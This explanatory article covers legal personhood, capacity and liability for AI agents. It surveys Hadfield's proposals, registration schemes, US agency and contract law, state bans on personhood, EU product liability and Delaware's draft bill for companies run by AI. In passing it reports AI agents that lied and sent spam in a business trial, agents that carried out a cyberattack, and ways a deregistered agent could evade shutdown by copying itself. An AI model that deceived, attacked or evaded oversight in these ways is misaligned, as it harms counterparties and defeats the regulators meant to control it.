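# Legal status, capacity and personhood for AI agents

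## What legal personhood is, and how Gillian Hadfield poses the question for AI agents

Legal personhood for AI agents is a proposal to let certain AI systems hold rights and duties in their own name. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a general instruction, makes a plan and acts on it with tools, such as by sending email or placing orders. AI agents now buy, sell, sign and publish with little human involvement, but no legal system clearly treats them as persons. Anyone who loses money to one has to find a human or a company to pursue. Lawyers, economists and legislators disagree about whether that arrangement can last, or whether AI agents need their own legal status so they can hold assets, make contracts, sue, and pay what a court orders.

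### Legal persons and what they can do

A legal person is anything the law lets hold rights and duties in its own name. Human beings are legal persons, and so are companies. A company can own a warehouse and owe money to a supplier, and it still owns the warehouse and owes the debt if every shareholder sells their shares. Its legal status doesn't depend on anyone believing that it thinks or feels. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), gives the less familiar examples of the Roman universitas (a collective body such as a town), the Hindu idol, the waqf (an Islamic endowment) and the river, all of which have acted through human officeholders.

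Legal capacity is narrower than legal personhood. It is the power to do a particular legal act, such as owning property, making a contract or suing, and a legal person may have some capacities and lack others. A small child can own a house but cannot sign a binding contract to sell it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives the example of ancient Athens, where only citizens could own land or go to court to enforce a contract. Citizenship was open only to native men who had two Athenian parents and had registered in their father's village unit, so other residents lacked these powers even though they were just as human. Personhood is therefore a bundle of capacities, and a legislature can grant some without the others. It could allow an AI agent to be sued without letting it own land, and supporters of such a law would not need to show that the software has a mind.

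A principal is the person or company an agent acts for, and much of the argument depends on who an AI agent's principal is. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, observes that people have always delegated work because they lack a skill or because someone else can do the job more efficiently. Agency law determines when the helper's acts bind the principal. A human helper is also a legal person, so a customer cheated by a dishonest sales representative can often sue the representative as well as the employer. Replacing the representative with software leaves only the employer to sue.

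Limited liability means that a company's owners are not liable for its debts beyond what they invested. If ten people each invest $10,000 in a company that fails owing $400,000, creditors can take whatever the company still has, but not the investors' houses. Limited liability often accompanies legal personhood, but the two are separate. In many American states, a general partnership is a legal entity, yet its partners are still liable for its debts. A legislature that made AI agents suable would therefore have to decide separately whether the people who own or deploy them stay liable too.

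### The AI agent told to make $1 million

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University with doctorates in both economics and law, treats legal personhood for AI agents as a problem of accountability, meaning whom an injured party can sue and what money is available to pay a judgment. The fullest statement of this view is *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield 2026), an essay posted in February 2026 and forthcoming in the journal PNAS. Hadfield argues there that debates about governing AI concentrate on what developers may and may not do, and take for granted the registries and procedures that any rule needs in order to work. The essay's three examples are AI agents, a registry for the most advanced AI models, and a licensed market of private regulators.

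The section on AI agents starts from a test that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who now heads Microsoft AI, proposed three years earlier in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023). The AI receives $100,000 and the instruction to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". Hadfield writes that, to succeed, the AI agent might commission a market survey, read up on product regulation and comply with it or not, sign supply contracts, arrange warehousing on terms that allocate risk and insurance, hire people for jobs it cannot do, and set prices.

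In Suleyman's version of the test, a human would still open the bank account and, in his words, "actually sign on the dotted line". Hadfield removes that person. *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (Hadfield, 2024), an earlier article for Fortune, already described the test as requiring software that controls a bank account and can enter into contracts. The legal puzzle depends on removing the human, because a human signatory would be an obvious party to each deal.

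Public attempts at the test have gone badly so far. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is a benchmark in which AI models think up real businesses and compete for profit. In early December 2026 its page showed fifteen businesses, which had made twelve sales in total. All of them had lost money, the worst $503. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a trial from earlier that year in which an AI agent had 24 hours with a working iPhone app, a checking account holding $250 and a virtual card with another $100. The agent brought in no new revenue, and the company reports that it lied and sent spam. An AI agent that is bad at business still raises the legal questions, because it can mislead a customer or leave a supplier unpaid just as easily as a profitable one, perhaps more easily. The trial also shows how quickly AI agents have become able to make purchases without a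 person completing each one. When Hadfield surveyed the AI agents of mid-2025, such as OpenAI's Operator, a user still had to type in a name and card number for every purchase.

Hadfield asks who is the party to the contract with the supplier, who is liable when the business breaks a regulation or infringes a patent, who answers for the people it hires, and who may sue when a competitor defrauds it. Unless someone can bring claims as well as defend against them, the business has no protection against being cheated.

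Hadfield gives two reasons not to settle too quickly on the natural answer, the user who gave the instruction. The practical reason is that the user may be hard to identify. They may have started the AI agent months ago and may not have disclosed a name at each step, and Hadfield pointed out in 2024 that no specific rule required them to. Even where a trail exists, following it costs money, and people enforce rules less often when enforcement is expensive.

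The other reason is that the user may not be liable even once the injured party has found them. Courts mostly hold people responsible for what they should have known to avoid. An AI agent with a general instruction may do things that its user could neither foresee nor prevent, and Hadfield predicted that the legal system would have "a very hard time" holding the user responsible for all of them. Hadfield and Koh point out that even strict product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm without proof of fault, has exceptions for causes the manufacturer could not foresee or control. They also note that agency law binds a principal only to acts within the authority that the agent had or appeared to have. That limit is workable when the instruction is "buy forty chairs", but it is hard to name a commercial act that falls outside "go make $1 million", and users may have no reliable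 technical way to block particular acts.

### Two ways to make someone answer

Hadfield sets out two legal regimes that could close the gap. Under the first, a government makes either the user who deploys an AI agent or the developer of the underlying model strictly liable for everything the agent does, including the contracts it signs, the documents it files with regulators and the prices it sets. Whether the harm was foreseeable doesn't matter, because the statute assigns the loss in advance. For this to work, the legislature must also require every AI agent to carry a public link to the human or company that answers for it, so that plaintiffs know where to deliver legal papers. States already require something similar of out-of-state businesses, which must name a local person whom claimants can sue.

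Under the second, AI agents sue and are sued directly. Hadfield sees "a reasonable chance" that markets will need this if AI agents become what their developers intend, and she draws her reasons from the history of the company. Roman municipalities could own property and make contracts separately from the people who ran them, and medieval rulers revived this arrangement when they chartered guilds and trading companies. It lasted because a commercial association is harder to deal with when every deal leads back to its members' assets. Each trading partner then has to find out who the members are and what they own, which is hard, and it is awkward to hold one member responsible for another's unforeseeable acts. Somebody with a claim against a company can instead look up its registered address and serve the papers there.

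The parallel supports some of these reasons better than others. A company may have thousands of owners who change from week to week, whereas an AI agent will often have a single user. If the public link required under strict liability worked properly, a supplier could look that user up in seconds, which would remove most of the tracing cost without any need for personhood. Unforeseeable acts are harder to deal with. A statute can make the user pay for them, but then anyone who sends an AI agent on a small errand takes on a risk with no obvious limit, and this will deter some useful errands. Hadfield and Koh expect new liability rules to change developers' incentives too, including how they turn a base model into an AI agent. Letting people sue the AI agent while shielding the user would cap the user's risk by leaving the rest of the loss with whoever the AI agent harmed.

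A plaintiff cannot collect a judgment from an AI agent with no means to pay, so Hadfield writes in a footnote that AI agents with personhood "will have to hold assets or insurance" to satisfy claims against them. Hadfield and Koh specify that the assets must be in the AI agent's own name, under its control, and open to seizure by a court. Hadfield does not say how much an AI agent must hold. Choosing an amount would be difficult, because an AI agent trading with $100,000 can easily do more than $100,000 of damage. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a registry with three tiers. The lowest only gives an AI agent a unique identifier. The middle tier adds legal protections as a reason to join, and the highest requires a surety bond, which is a guarantor's promise to pay up to a set sum if the AI agent defaults. Werbach expects the registry to generate the information insurers would need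 to price such risks.

In her footnote, Hadfield also mentions internal rules. Company law imposes duties of loyalty and care on directors and requires a shareholder vote on some decisions. A law of AI personhood could similarly regulate how an AI agent relates to its user or to the developer of its model, so the second regime would involve much more than a right to appear in court.

Hadfield's 2024 article says that the step after registration "can go one of two ways, or both". A legislature could, for example, make an AI agent suable while keeping its user liable for whatever the agent cannot pay. Hadfield expected in that article that lawmakers would probably need to create a separate legal status for AI agents once these agents outnumbered humans. Hadfield and Koh, writing for economists a year later, were if anything less confident about personhood, listing both routes as possible and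 choosing neither.

### Registration, and how it becomes an off-switch

Hadfield firmly recommends registration, a public record that identifies an AI agent and either whoever answers for it or the assets and duties it holds in its own name. Both strict liability and legal personhood for AI agents depend on such a record. Under strict liability, a claimant can use it to find which human being or company to sue. If AI agents are legal persons, it can be used to establish which agent made a contract and what property that agent owns. A government can therefore start building the registry before it has decided whether AI agents should be legal persons.

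States have long required people and businesses to be identifiable. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames on its population in the fourth century BCE so that it could tax and conscript people, and today a new business has to file a unique name, an address and the name of someone who can accept a lawsuit. Hadfield complained in 2024 that AI agents, by contrast, could "set up shop wherever and whenever they like". Private registries might meet part of the need, but Hadfield notes that they govern only their own members and the parties to a transaction. A bystander whom an AI agent injures is in neither group, and so needs a public record.

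Hadfield would rely on the people who deal with AI agents to enforce registration. Anyone transacting with an agent would have a legal duty to check that its registration is valid, much as employers must check that a new hire may work in the country and banks must check that a business exists before opening an account for it. If an agent broke the law, or its developer trained it in a way the rules forbid, a regulator who found out would revoke the agent's registration. Any supplier, bank or customer who checked would then have to refuse the deal. The software might still be running, but it could no longer earn anything from people who obey the law. That prospect would give developers a reason to train their agents with care.

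Deregistration works only if counterparties check an AI agent's status, so a deregistered agent could keep operating by dealing with those who ignore the duty to check or are in countries without one. Copying is a further difficulty, because software can run in many places at once and an AI agent could disappear and reappear as a nominally new one. Hadfield conceded in 2024 that deciding what counts as one AI agent is a thorny question, but thought it "eminently doable" because the law draws artificial boundaries all the time. A business, for example, has to dissolve formally before it ceases to exist. The argument is reasonable but limited, since a company cannot quickly make thousands of copies of itself.

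A registry also creates a history, and Hadfield and Koh ask how much of it to keep, and whether one broken contract, perhaps an accident, should put an AI agent on a permanent blacklist. Records support cooperation because future partners can punish bad behaviour, but long records can also concentrate all the business among a few AI agents with old, favourable ones. Hadfield and Koh cite a theoretical model by the economist Harry Pei of communities whose members can tamper with their own records. In the model, cooperation always collapses when the players have long lives, but sometimes survives when they have moderately long ones. Software has no natural lifespan, so the registry's designers would in effect set one for AI agents.

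### The August 2026 identifier scheme

Six months after the PNAS essay, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) published a more detailed design. Their article was informed by a workshop that Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, had held on August 8 and 9 with twenty-five people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. One of its motivating cases is a cyberattack that AI agents from OpenAI had carried out autonomously on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators eventually traced the agents to OpenAI, but Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu worry that the next agents might have an owner who has hidden the connection, or no owner at all.

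The scheme uses a code that ties an AI agent to a responsible legal person without revealing who that person is. The article calls this code a pairwise pseudonymous identifier.

1. The AI agent registers with a third-party registry, which links it to its principal and issues the identifier.
2. The registry also stores a profile. This records the models the AI agent runs on and the evaluations they have undergone, the company that provides it, the principal's identity, and what the AI agent may do and on whose approval. Other fields, such as a general statement of its purpose, depend on the setting.
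3. When the AI agent proposes a deal, the other side decides how much to check. It can ignore identity altogether, confirm that an identifier exists, or ask the registry for particular parts of the profile. A bank facing a large transfer might insist on seeing the authorisation or the principal's name.
4. A neutral third party can hold the sensitive data in escrow. If the AI agent causes harm, legal process can open as much of the file as the case requires, and the injured party learns whom to sue.

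Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a license plate, which is informative mainly to those who can query the registry. Because AI agents can split into versions, copy themselves or merge, the system would record their genealogy. It would also have to work for agents that exist for anywhere from 20 milliseconds to 20 years. Requirements would be stricter when the stakes are higher, as they are for people, who need identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash. An AI agent might have to show more for activities such as renting AI chips or synthesising biological material.

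In Hadfield's terms, the workshop's scheme belongs to the first regime, because every identifier leads to an existing legal person. It is also less demanding than the PNAS proposal and much easier to start, since it needs no new legislation or government body and could begin with companies adopting existing technical standards. But counterparties may ignore the registry, so nobody can use it to shut an agent down. An operator who wants to stay hidden would not register their AI agent, and the agent would lose only the business of those who choose to check. The article separately discusses a related problem with payments, where an AI agent shut out of ordinary banking could turn to cryptocurrency, which has no identity layer.

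Hadfield and colleagues define legal personhood as the ability to sue and be sued as a separate legal actor. They call it "a flexible bundle of rights and responsibilities", which governments should grant selectively. They mention bills in Argentina and Delaware, and the A-corp, a proposed entity that humans would own and AI agents would operate. Personhood could carry duties, such as paying tax on earnings and acting loyally toward a principal. It could also help trade, because a supplier may hesitate to deal with an AI agent that it cannot sue for breach of contract. They set aside the separate argument that AI agents might deserve personhood for their own wellbeing, because it was beyond the workshop's scope.

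However, they think it is unclear whether accountability requires any of this, or whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. Tort law, property law and the legal personhood that companies already have can all make someone answer for an AI agent without giving the agent rights. This position is more reserved than the one in the PNAS essay, but it comes from three authors drawing on a workshop, and Hadfield's own essay had made personhood conditional on how the technology develops. Their main practical worry is that a business could evade liability by moving its riskiest dealings into an AI agent with legal standing and little money, leaving its creditors to sue the agent.

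## Current law, in which a human or company answers for the agent

An AI agent is not a legal person, but it can make a binding contract almost anywhere in the United States because the law treats the software as equipment. If an AI agent orders forty chairs, its user has ordered them, much as the owner of a vending machine sells the snacks it dispenses. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, finds only one possible case of a government recognising an AI as a person. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had granted citizenship to a robot named Sophia, but it never released any documents, and Liebman thinks the announcement was probably a publicity stunt.

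### Contracts that no human has read

In 1999 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for American states, published the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Every state except New York has since adopted it. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract between their users even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human. The Act defines an electronic agent as any program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without an individual's review, so the term covers current AI agents as well as 1990s ordering systems. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 gives these contracts similar protection, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

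The weak point in current law is attributing an AI agent's actions to its user, because the agent may do something the user never wanted. The official comments to the uniform act treat the program as a tool and its user as responsible for the results. The act's drafters also foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition if they did.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) mentions a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. If the bot is a tool, its user owes the $31.43. The uniform act lets people undo some mistakes they make while dealing with somebody else's program, such as typing 100 instead of 10, if the program gave them no chance to correct the error. It has no such rule for people whose own program made the mistake, so they have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which seldom helps against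 a seller who did nothing wrong.

### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

The American Law Institute's summary of agency law, the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", not as agents. Courts often follow the Restatement, which defines agency as a relationship that both sides consent to and in which the agent owes the principal loyalty. A program does not meet this definition because it cannot give legal consent and nobody can sue it for disloyalty.

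*Governing AI Agents* points out that the Restatement qualifies this view with the words "at present" and cites only one article in support. John Fischer had already argued the opposite in 1997, writing that when a principal uses a computer as it would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Matthew Scherer later added that agency law already accounts for agents who use discretion and sometimes disobey. By contrast, Anthony Bellia thought that a relationship between a person and a bot would be unrecognisable as agency, and Shawn Bayern thought that agency law would needlessly complicate cases where an algorithm does something unexpected.

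The disagreement affects who pays. A human agent has actual authority to do what the principal asked and whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Riedl and Desai imagine a principal who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. and will spend up to $100. An agent who picks a $95 courier over a $75 postal service has probably stayed within that authority. An agent who spends $150 has probably exceeded it and would have to cover the extra $50. But if the principal's conduct led the courier to believe that the agent could spend $150, the agent had apparent authority, and the principal owes the courier the full price despite the private limit. The principal can then try to recover the $50 from the agent. An AI agent has no money of its own, so the user or the courier bears the loss.

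Treating an AI agent as a tool therefore exposes users to more liability in contract cases, because it binds them even to deals that a human agent would have had no authority to make. In accident cases, users are better off, because the owner of a tool is usually liable only for their own carelessness, whereas an employer must usually pay when an employee carelessly injures someone at work, however careful the employer was. Simon Chesterman, quoted in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that agency law would improve matters for highly autonomous systems, because a principal can escape liability for acts outside the agent's authority and the scheme presumes that the agent bears some responsibility.

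### Who is liable for harm

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused foreseeable harm. That is much easier to show against a user who gave an AI agent unlimited access to a bank account and ignored a week of warnings than against one who set sensible limits and checked them. Product liability law makes the manufacturer responsible when a defect in a product's design or construction, or a missing warning, injures someone. American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies, the company behind a chatbot app, over the death of a fourteen-year-old user.

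Neither rule works well for wrongs that depend on what someone knew. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder who replaces a start-up's staff with AI agents, one of which writes glowing forecasts for investors. If the forecasts are false, a human employee who wrote them might have committed fraud, and the start-up would answer for that employee. But fraud generally requires someone who knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, and the founder may never have read the forecasts. Kolt considers it a challenge to hold the founder vicariously liable, meaning liable for another's wrong, when the AI agents act autonomously and have no legal personhood.

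The best-known decision so far involved a much simpler system, the chatbot on Air Canada's website. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at the normal price and applied for the difference, but Air Canada refused.

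In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate, and that the customer had no duty to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts. Because the defendant was a large airline with a known address, the tribunal did not have to work out who operated the chatbot.

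### Andon Market

*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices, hires the employees and posts monthly updates on the shop's blog.

The agent Luna does much of a shop manager's job but cannot be anyone's employer, because an employment contract needs a legal person on each side. The person or company that operates the shop is the employer and owes the wages and payroll taxes. The operator is also the legal buyer of the stock and the legal seller to customers. If Luna rejected a job applicant because of age, the applicant would bring the claim against the operator. California's employment discrimination rules have expressly covered automated hiring decisions since October 2025.

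These answers are easy to apply to a physical shop. But a supplier who knows Luna only through email may not know whose credit it is relying on, which Riedl and Desai call the disclosure problem. When a human agent hides that they are acting for a principal, agency law makes the agent personally liable on the contract. The supplier lacks that fallback when the agent is software.

### An invented example

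Suppose a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to run an online shop. The agent orders $150,000 of electric heaters on credit and never pays the supplier. A faulty heater injures a customer, causing $400,000 of loss. The claims total $550,000, and the original $100,000 is still in the account.

If the user traded in their own name and the AI agent is a tool, the user owes the supplier $150,000, even if the agent had permission to spend only $100,000. Under agency law, the outcome would depend on whether the user had done anything to suggest that the agent could buy on credit. Courts have not settled which approach applies to software with this much discretion.

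The customer can sue the heater's manufacturer. In many states the customer can also sue the user, because anyone in the business of selling products is strictly liable for selling a defective one. Other states protect a retailer who did nothing wrong, as long as the manufacturer can pay. The liability of the AI agent's developer is the most contested. The developer would probably be liable only if a flaw in the AI contributed to the injury, for example if the agent had read a recall notice and sold the heater anyway. In the worst case the user owes both claims in full and has to cover $450,000 of the total from insurance, savings or the sale of a house.

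The result changes if the user first set up a limited liability company with the $100,000, because the company then owes both debts. If the manufacturer pays nothing and the company has no insurance, the two creditors divide the account in proportion to their claims. The supplier gets about $27,300 and the customer about $72,700, and the user loses only the investment. A court can make the owner pay in exceptional cases, such as when the owner deliberately left the company with too little money, and the user would still be liable for their own carelessness. Outside those cases, the user has legally limited their liability by using a company, which is what critics fear businesses would do with AI personhood.

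If nobody can find the user, the user still owes the money, but the supplier has nowhere to deliver the lawsuit. The supplier can ask a court to make the bank or the sales platform disclose the account holder's name, and to freeze the $100,000 in the meantime. This is slow and may fail if the money is in cryptocurrency. The customer is better placed, because the manufacturer can still be found and the platform may be liable too. A California appeals court held in 2020 that Amazon could be strictly liable for an outside seller's laptop battery that exploded, but the Texas Supreme Court rejected similar liability a year later.

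An AI agent may also keep running after its principal is gone. If the user dies, debts from before the death become claims against the estate, and creditors have a limited time to file them. A human agent's actual authority ends once the agent learns of the principal's death, but no settled rule covers a program that keeps ordering heaters. A court might make the estate pay for those later orders, especially if the executor knew about the AI agent and left it running. It might instead find that there was no contract, and then the supplier could ask only for its heaters back. If the user was a company that has since dissolved, creditors generally have a few years to make a claim. After that, there may be no one left to sue, even if the AI agent is still trading.

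### States that have ruled personhood out

Several American legislatures have forbidden AI personhood, beginning with Idaho in 2022. Under the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood". AI was a minor part of the debate. Liebman's history of the statute shows that its sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, was responding largely to farmers who feared legal rights for livestock. The first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", terms that arguably covered people and companies. Her revised version added the word "nonhuman" and protected every kind of entity that Idaho recognised before July 1, 2022.

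Utah followed in 2024 with *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Code, 2024), which prohibits any governmental entity from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, along with land, plants, weather and astronomical objects. The ban covers courts and the legislature, although a later legislature could repeal it. The chapter's definition of "legal personhood" (Utah Code, 2024) includes the rights and obligations of a person other than an individual, so the ban rules out company-style as well as human-style status for AI agents. In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, challenged the statute in court, arguing in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the statute is vague and unconstitutional.

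North Dakota considered a broader ban, which would have denied AI both personhood and "any right personhood entails", according to a markup from the North Dakota Legislative Assembly. That wording would have covered a single capacity, such as the power to sue, which the Idaho and Utah statutes do not clearly address. Legislators replaced it with a definition in the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, which became law in 2023 and excludes AI from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. A statute that lets "any person" sue therefore does not let an AI agent sue. Liebman notes, however, that the final version does not forbid granting personhood. The legislature could still give AI agents a capacity by naming them in a statute.

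The most detailed text, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, was introduced in September 2025 and has not passed. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them personhood, marriage and property. It would void any appointments of AI systems as officers, directors or managers, appointments that Delaware's draft bill would permit. It would also void any attempt to hold an AI system liable. The owner or user who directed the AI would answer for harm, and the developer or manufacturer for defects. Calling a system "aligned" would not by itself reduce anyone's liability.

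The drafting of Ohio's House Bill 469 leaves some gaps. "Owner" includes anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates the system, so a developer and a customer could both qualify, and the bill has no rule for dividing a loss between them. One section seems to make owners and users pay for all harm, but the next treats poor supervision as possible negligence, which would hardly matter if they were already liable without fault. Strohacker (2025) notes in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, written for the legislature's research service, that the bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term. The bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page, and it will lapse if the legislature does not pass it by the end of the year.

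In September 2026, Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, proposed a Kentucky law confirming that AI is not a person and cannot serve as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, describes the aim as preventing people from escaping responsibility because they used AI to carry out a crime. Republicans sponsored the Idaho and Utah statutes, so the idea has support in both parties. Missouri legislators have considered *HB 1746*, a House bill much like Ohio's.

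Supporters of a ban on AI personhood argue that personhood would give companies something else to blame. In the Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, an Oklahoma legislator named Maynard gives the example of a self-driving car company that blames its technology for a crash. With a ban in place, he said, "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". Air Canada tried a defence of this kind, and the tribunal rejected it without needing a special statute. Personhood alone wouldn't have protected the airline from liability either, because an airline answers for what its human ticket clerks tell customers, even though they are legal persons. Owners escape debts through limited liability, which the Idaho, Utah and North Dakota laws don't change. Ohio's bill does address it, and would let claimants reach a parent company that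 deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary.

None of these laws would lead anyone to the missing user in the heater example. Ohio would require owners to notify the authorities after a serious injury, but an owner in hiding could ignore that duty. Registration would be a more direct remedy.

### Europe's turn to product liability

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The non-binding resolution also suggested compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of robots. More than 150 experts objected to electronic personhood in an open letter in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it. By October 2020 the Parliament had concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

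The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A manufacturer must compensate people for injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. A court must consider an AI system's ability to keep learning after sale when judging whether it was defective. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The European Commission also proposed a directive to help people suing over AI on the basis of fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

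The directive is better than the American bans at finding someone to pay for an injury. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can seek compensation from the importer or the manufacturer's representative, or, if there is neither, from the company that stored and shipped the product. A shop that cannot name its supplier within a month may also become liable. The directive provides these substitutes only for a missing manufacturer, not for a missing user. It also excludes purely financial loss, so the heater supplier could not use it to recover the unpaid $150,000. The directive allows but does not require member states to set up a fund for injured people when the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist.

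## The Delaware and Argentine bills for companies run by AI

Delaware and Argentina are considering laws that would let an AI agent run a company. Under both proposals, the company would be the legal person, as any company is, and the AI agent would only do the managers' work. Some scholars think existing American company law already allows something more radical.

### Companies with no members

Law professor Shawn Bayern described the method in articles from 2014 onward. It uses the limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's owners, called members, can arrange its management almost however they like in a contract called the operating agreement.

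1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the LLC to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The person transfers the software, and any money it needs, to the LLC.
4. The person withdraws, leaving an LLC that has no members and follows the software's decisions.

The software would still not be a legal person, but it would control one that can own property, sign contracts and go to court. The last step is the weakest, because a model statute that many states follow dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argued that the founder could waive this rule in the operating agreement, and that two LLCs could own each other in states that require a member. A judge might well refuse to enforce an agreement that defeats the statute so completely.

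John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, and the law professor Daniel Gervais took up the idea in a 2023 essay in *Science*. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) says the essay argued that nothing in several states' law clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state, whose office registers companies. GovTech reported that she had earlier told the state's AI commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC, because Delaware's rules contain various "human touches". The two views are compatible because in Bayern's method a human starts the company and leaves later.

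### Delaware's draft bill

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated June 2, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which an AI agent manages and a single member owns. AICs could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a temporary programme in which officials exempt approved businesses from some rules and supervise them closely. Quinn reported on November 19 that nobody had yet introduced the bill. State Representative Cyndie Romer told Spotlight Delaware that the legislature would not consider it until 2027. The bill would need a three-fifths majority in each house because it imposes taxes and fees, including $1,000 a year on every AIC.

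An AIC could sue and be sued in its own name and pursue any lawful purpose except banking. The draft makes the AI agent "an agent of the AIC", whereas the Restatement treats programs as instrumentalities. The draft would also presume that the AIC knows any fact its AI agent holds or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts. If a start-up's founder never read the AI agent's false forecasts, a deceived investor could therefore still sue the AIC for fraud without first finding a human who knew the truth.

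Under the draft, only the member may start a lawsuit to enforce the AIC's rights. If a competitor defrauded the AIC, the AI agent could not sue without the member's help. However, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the draft's principal author, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file and defend lawsuits.

During the pilot, an individual could not be the member of an AIC, because the sandbox rules accept applications only from entities organised under Delaware law and make the successful applicant the sole member. An individual would first have to form an ordinary Delaware company. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the member can be "a person or an entity", and the chapter on AICs does list individuals, but that chapter is subject to the sandbox rules. The wider definition would matter if Delaware later offered AICs outside the sandbox, which Patibanda-Sanchez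 hopes to do if the test succeeds.

AICs could also test their businesses only with other entities, so Andon Market, which sells to passers-by, could not operate as an AIC. This would keep consumers from dealing directly with an AIC, but its products could still injure them.

A committee with ten voting members would decide who may take part. The secretary of state would chair it, and the other members would be the attorney general, the chief justice, the head of the AI commission, and six appointees. Applicants would have to list every rule they want waived, describe the risks to customers and outsiders, prove that they have enough money, and explain how they would wind the business down. They would also have to swear that they have the technical and operational ability to terminate the AI agent. The draft does not require them to demonstrate this ability, although the committee could ask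 for more information. The committee could not waive criminal or consumer protection law, and an agency could veto a waiver of the rules it enforces. Rejected applicants would have no right of appeal.

Before dealing with a counterparty, an AIC would have to disclose who its member is, that the member has a liability shield, that Delaware does not endorse the business, when the test will end, and how to complain. The AI agent would keep a signed record of every action it takes, and the member would keep the business's records for at least two years after leaving the programme.

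The secretary of state could immediately suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the participant was breaking the rules or harming the public. A creditor could ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC that had too little capital. An AIC would also dissolve if it lost its only member, so Bayern's method would not work with an AIC. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the programme would end after 30 months.

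### Capital and the liability shield

The member would not owe an AIC's debts merely because it owns the AIC. This protection is strongest while the AIC is "adequately capitalized", which means that it meets five conditions:

1. It can continue as a going concern.
2. It has enough capital for the businesses it is in.
3. It can pay its debts as they fall due.
4. Its total assets exceed its liabilities, including possible ones such as a pending lawsuit, by more than a minimum capital amount.
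5. Its cash and easily sold securities at least equal that minimum.

The secretary of state would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. Hadfield's call for AI agents to hold assets or insurance also left the amount open.

If the AIC meets all five conditions when it does something harmful, a claimant cannot make the member pay just by arguing that the AIC was the member's tool or agent. If it fails any of them, the claimant can make that argument but still has to win it. Even a well-funded AIC would not protect a member who used it for fraud or a "willful violation of law", which the draft defines to include conduct the member should have known was of a prohibited kind. The member would also be liable for allowing business it knew or should have known fell outside the AIC's stated purpose. A purpose as broad as "make $1 million" would exclude very little, but the draft requires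 a reasonably detailed description.

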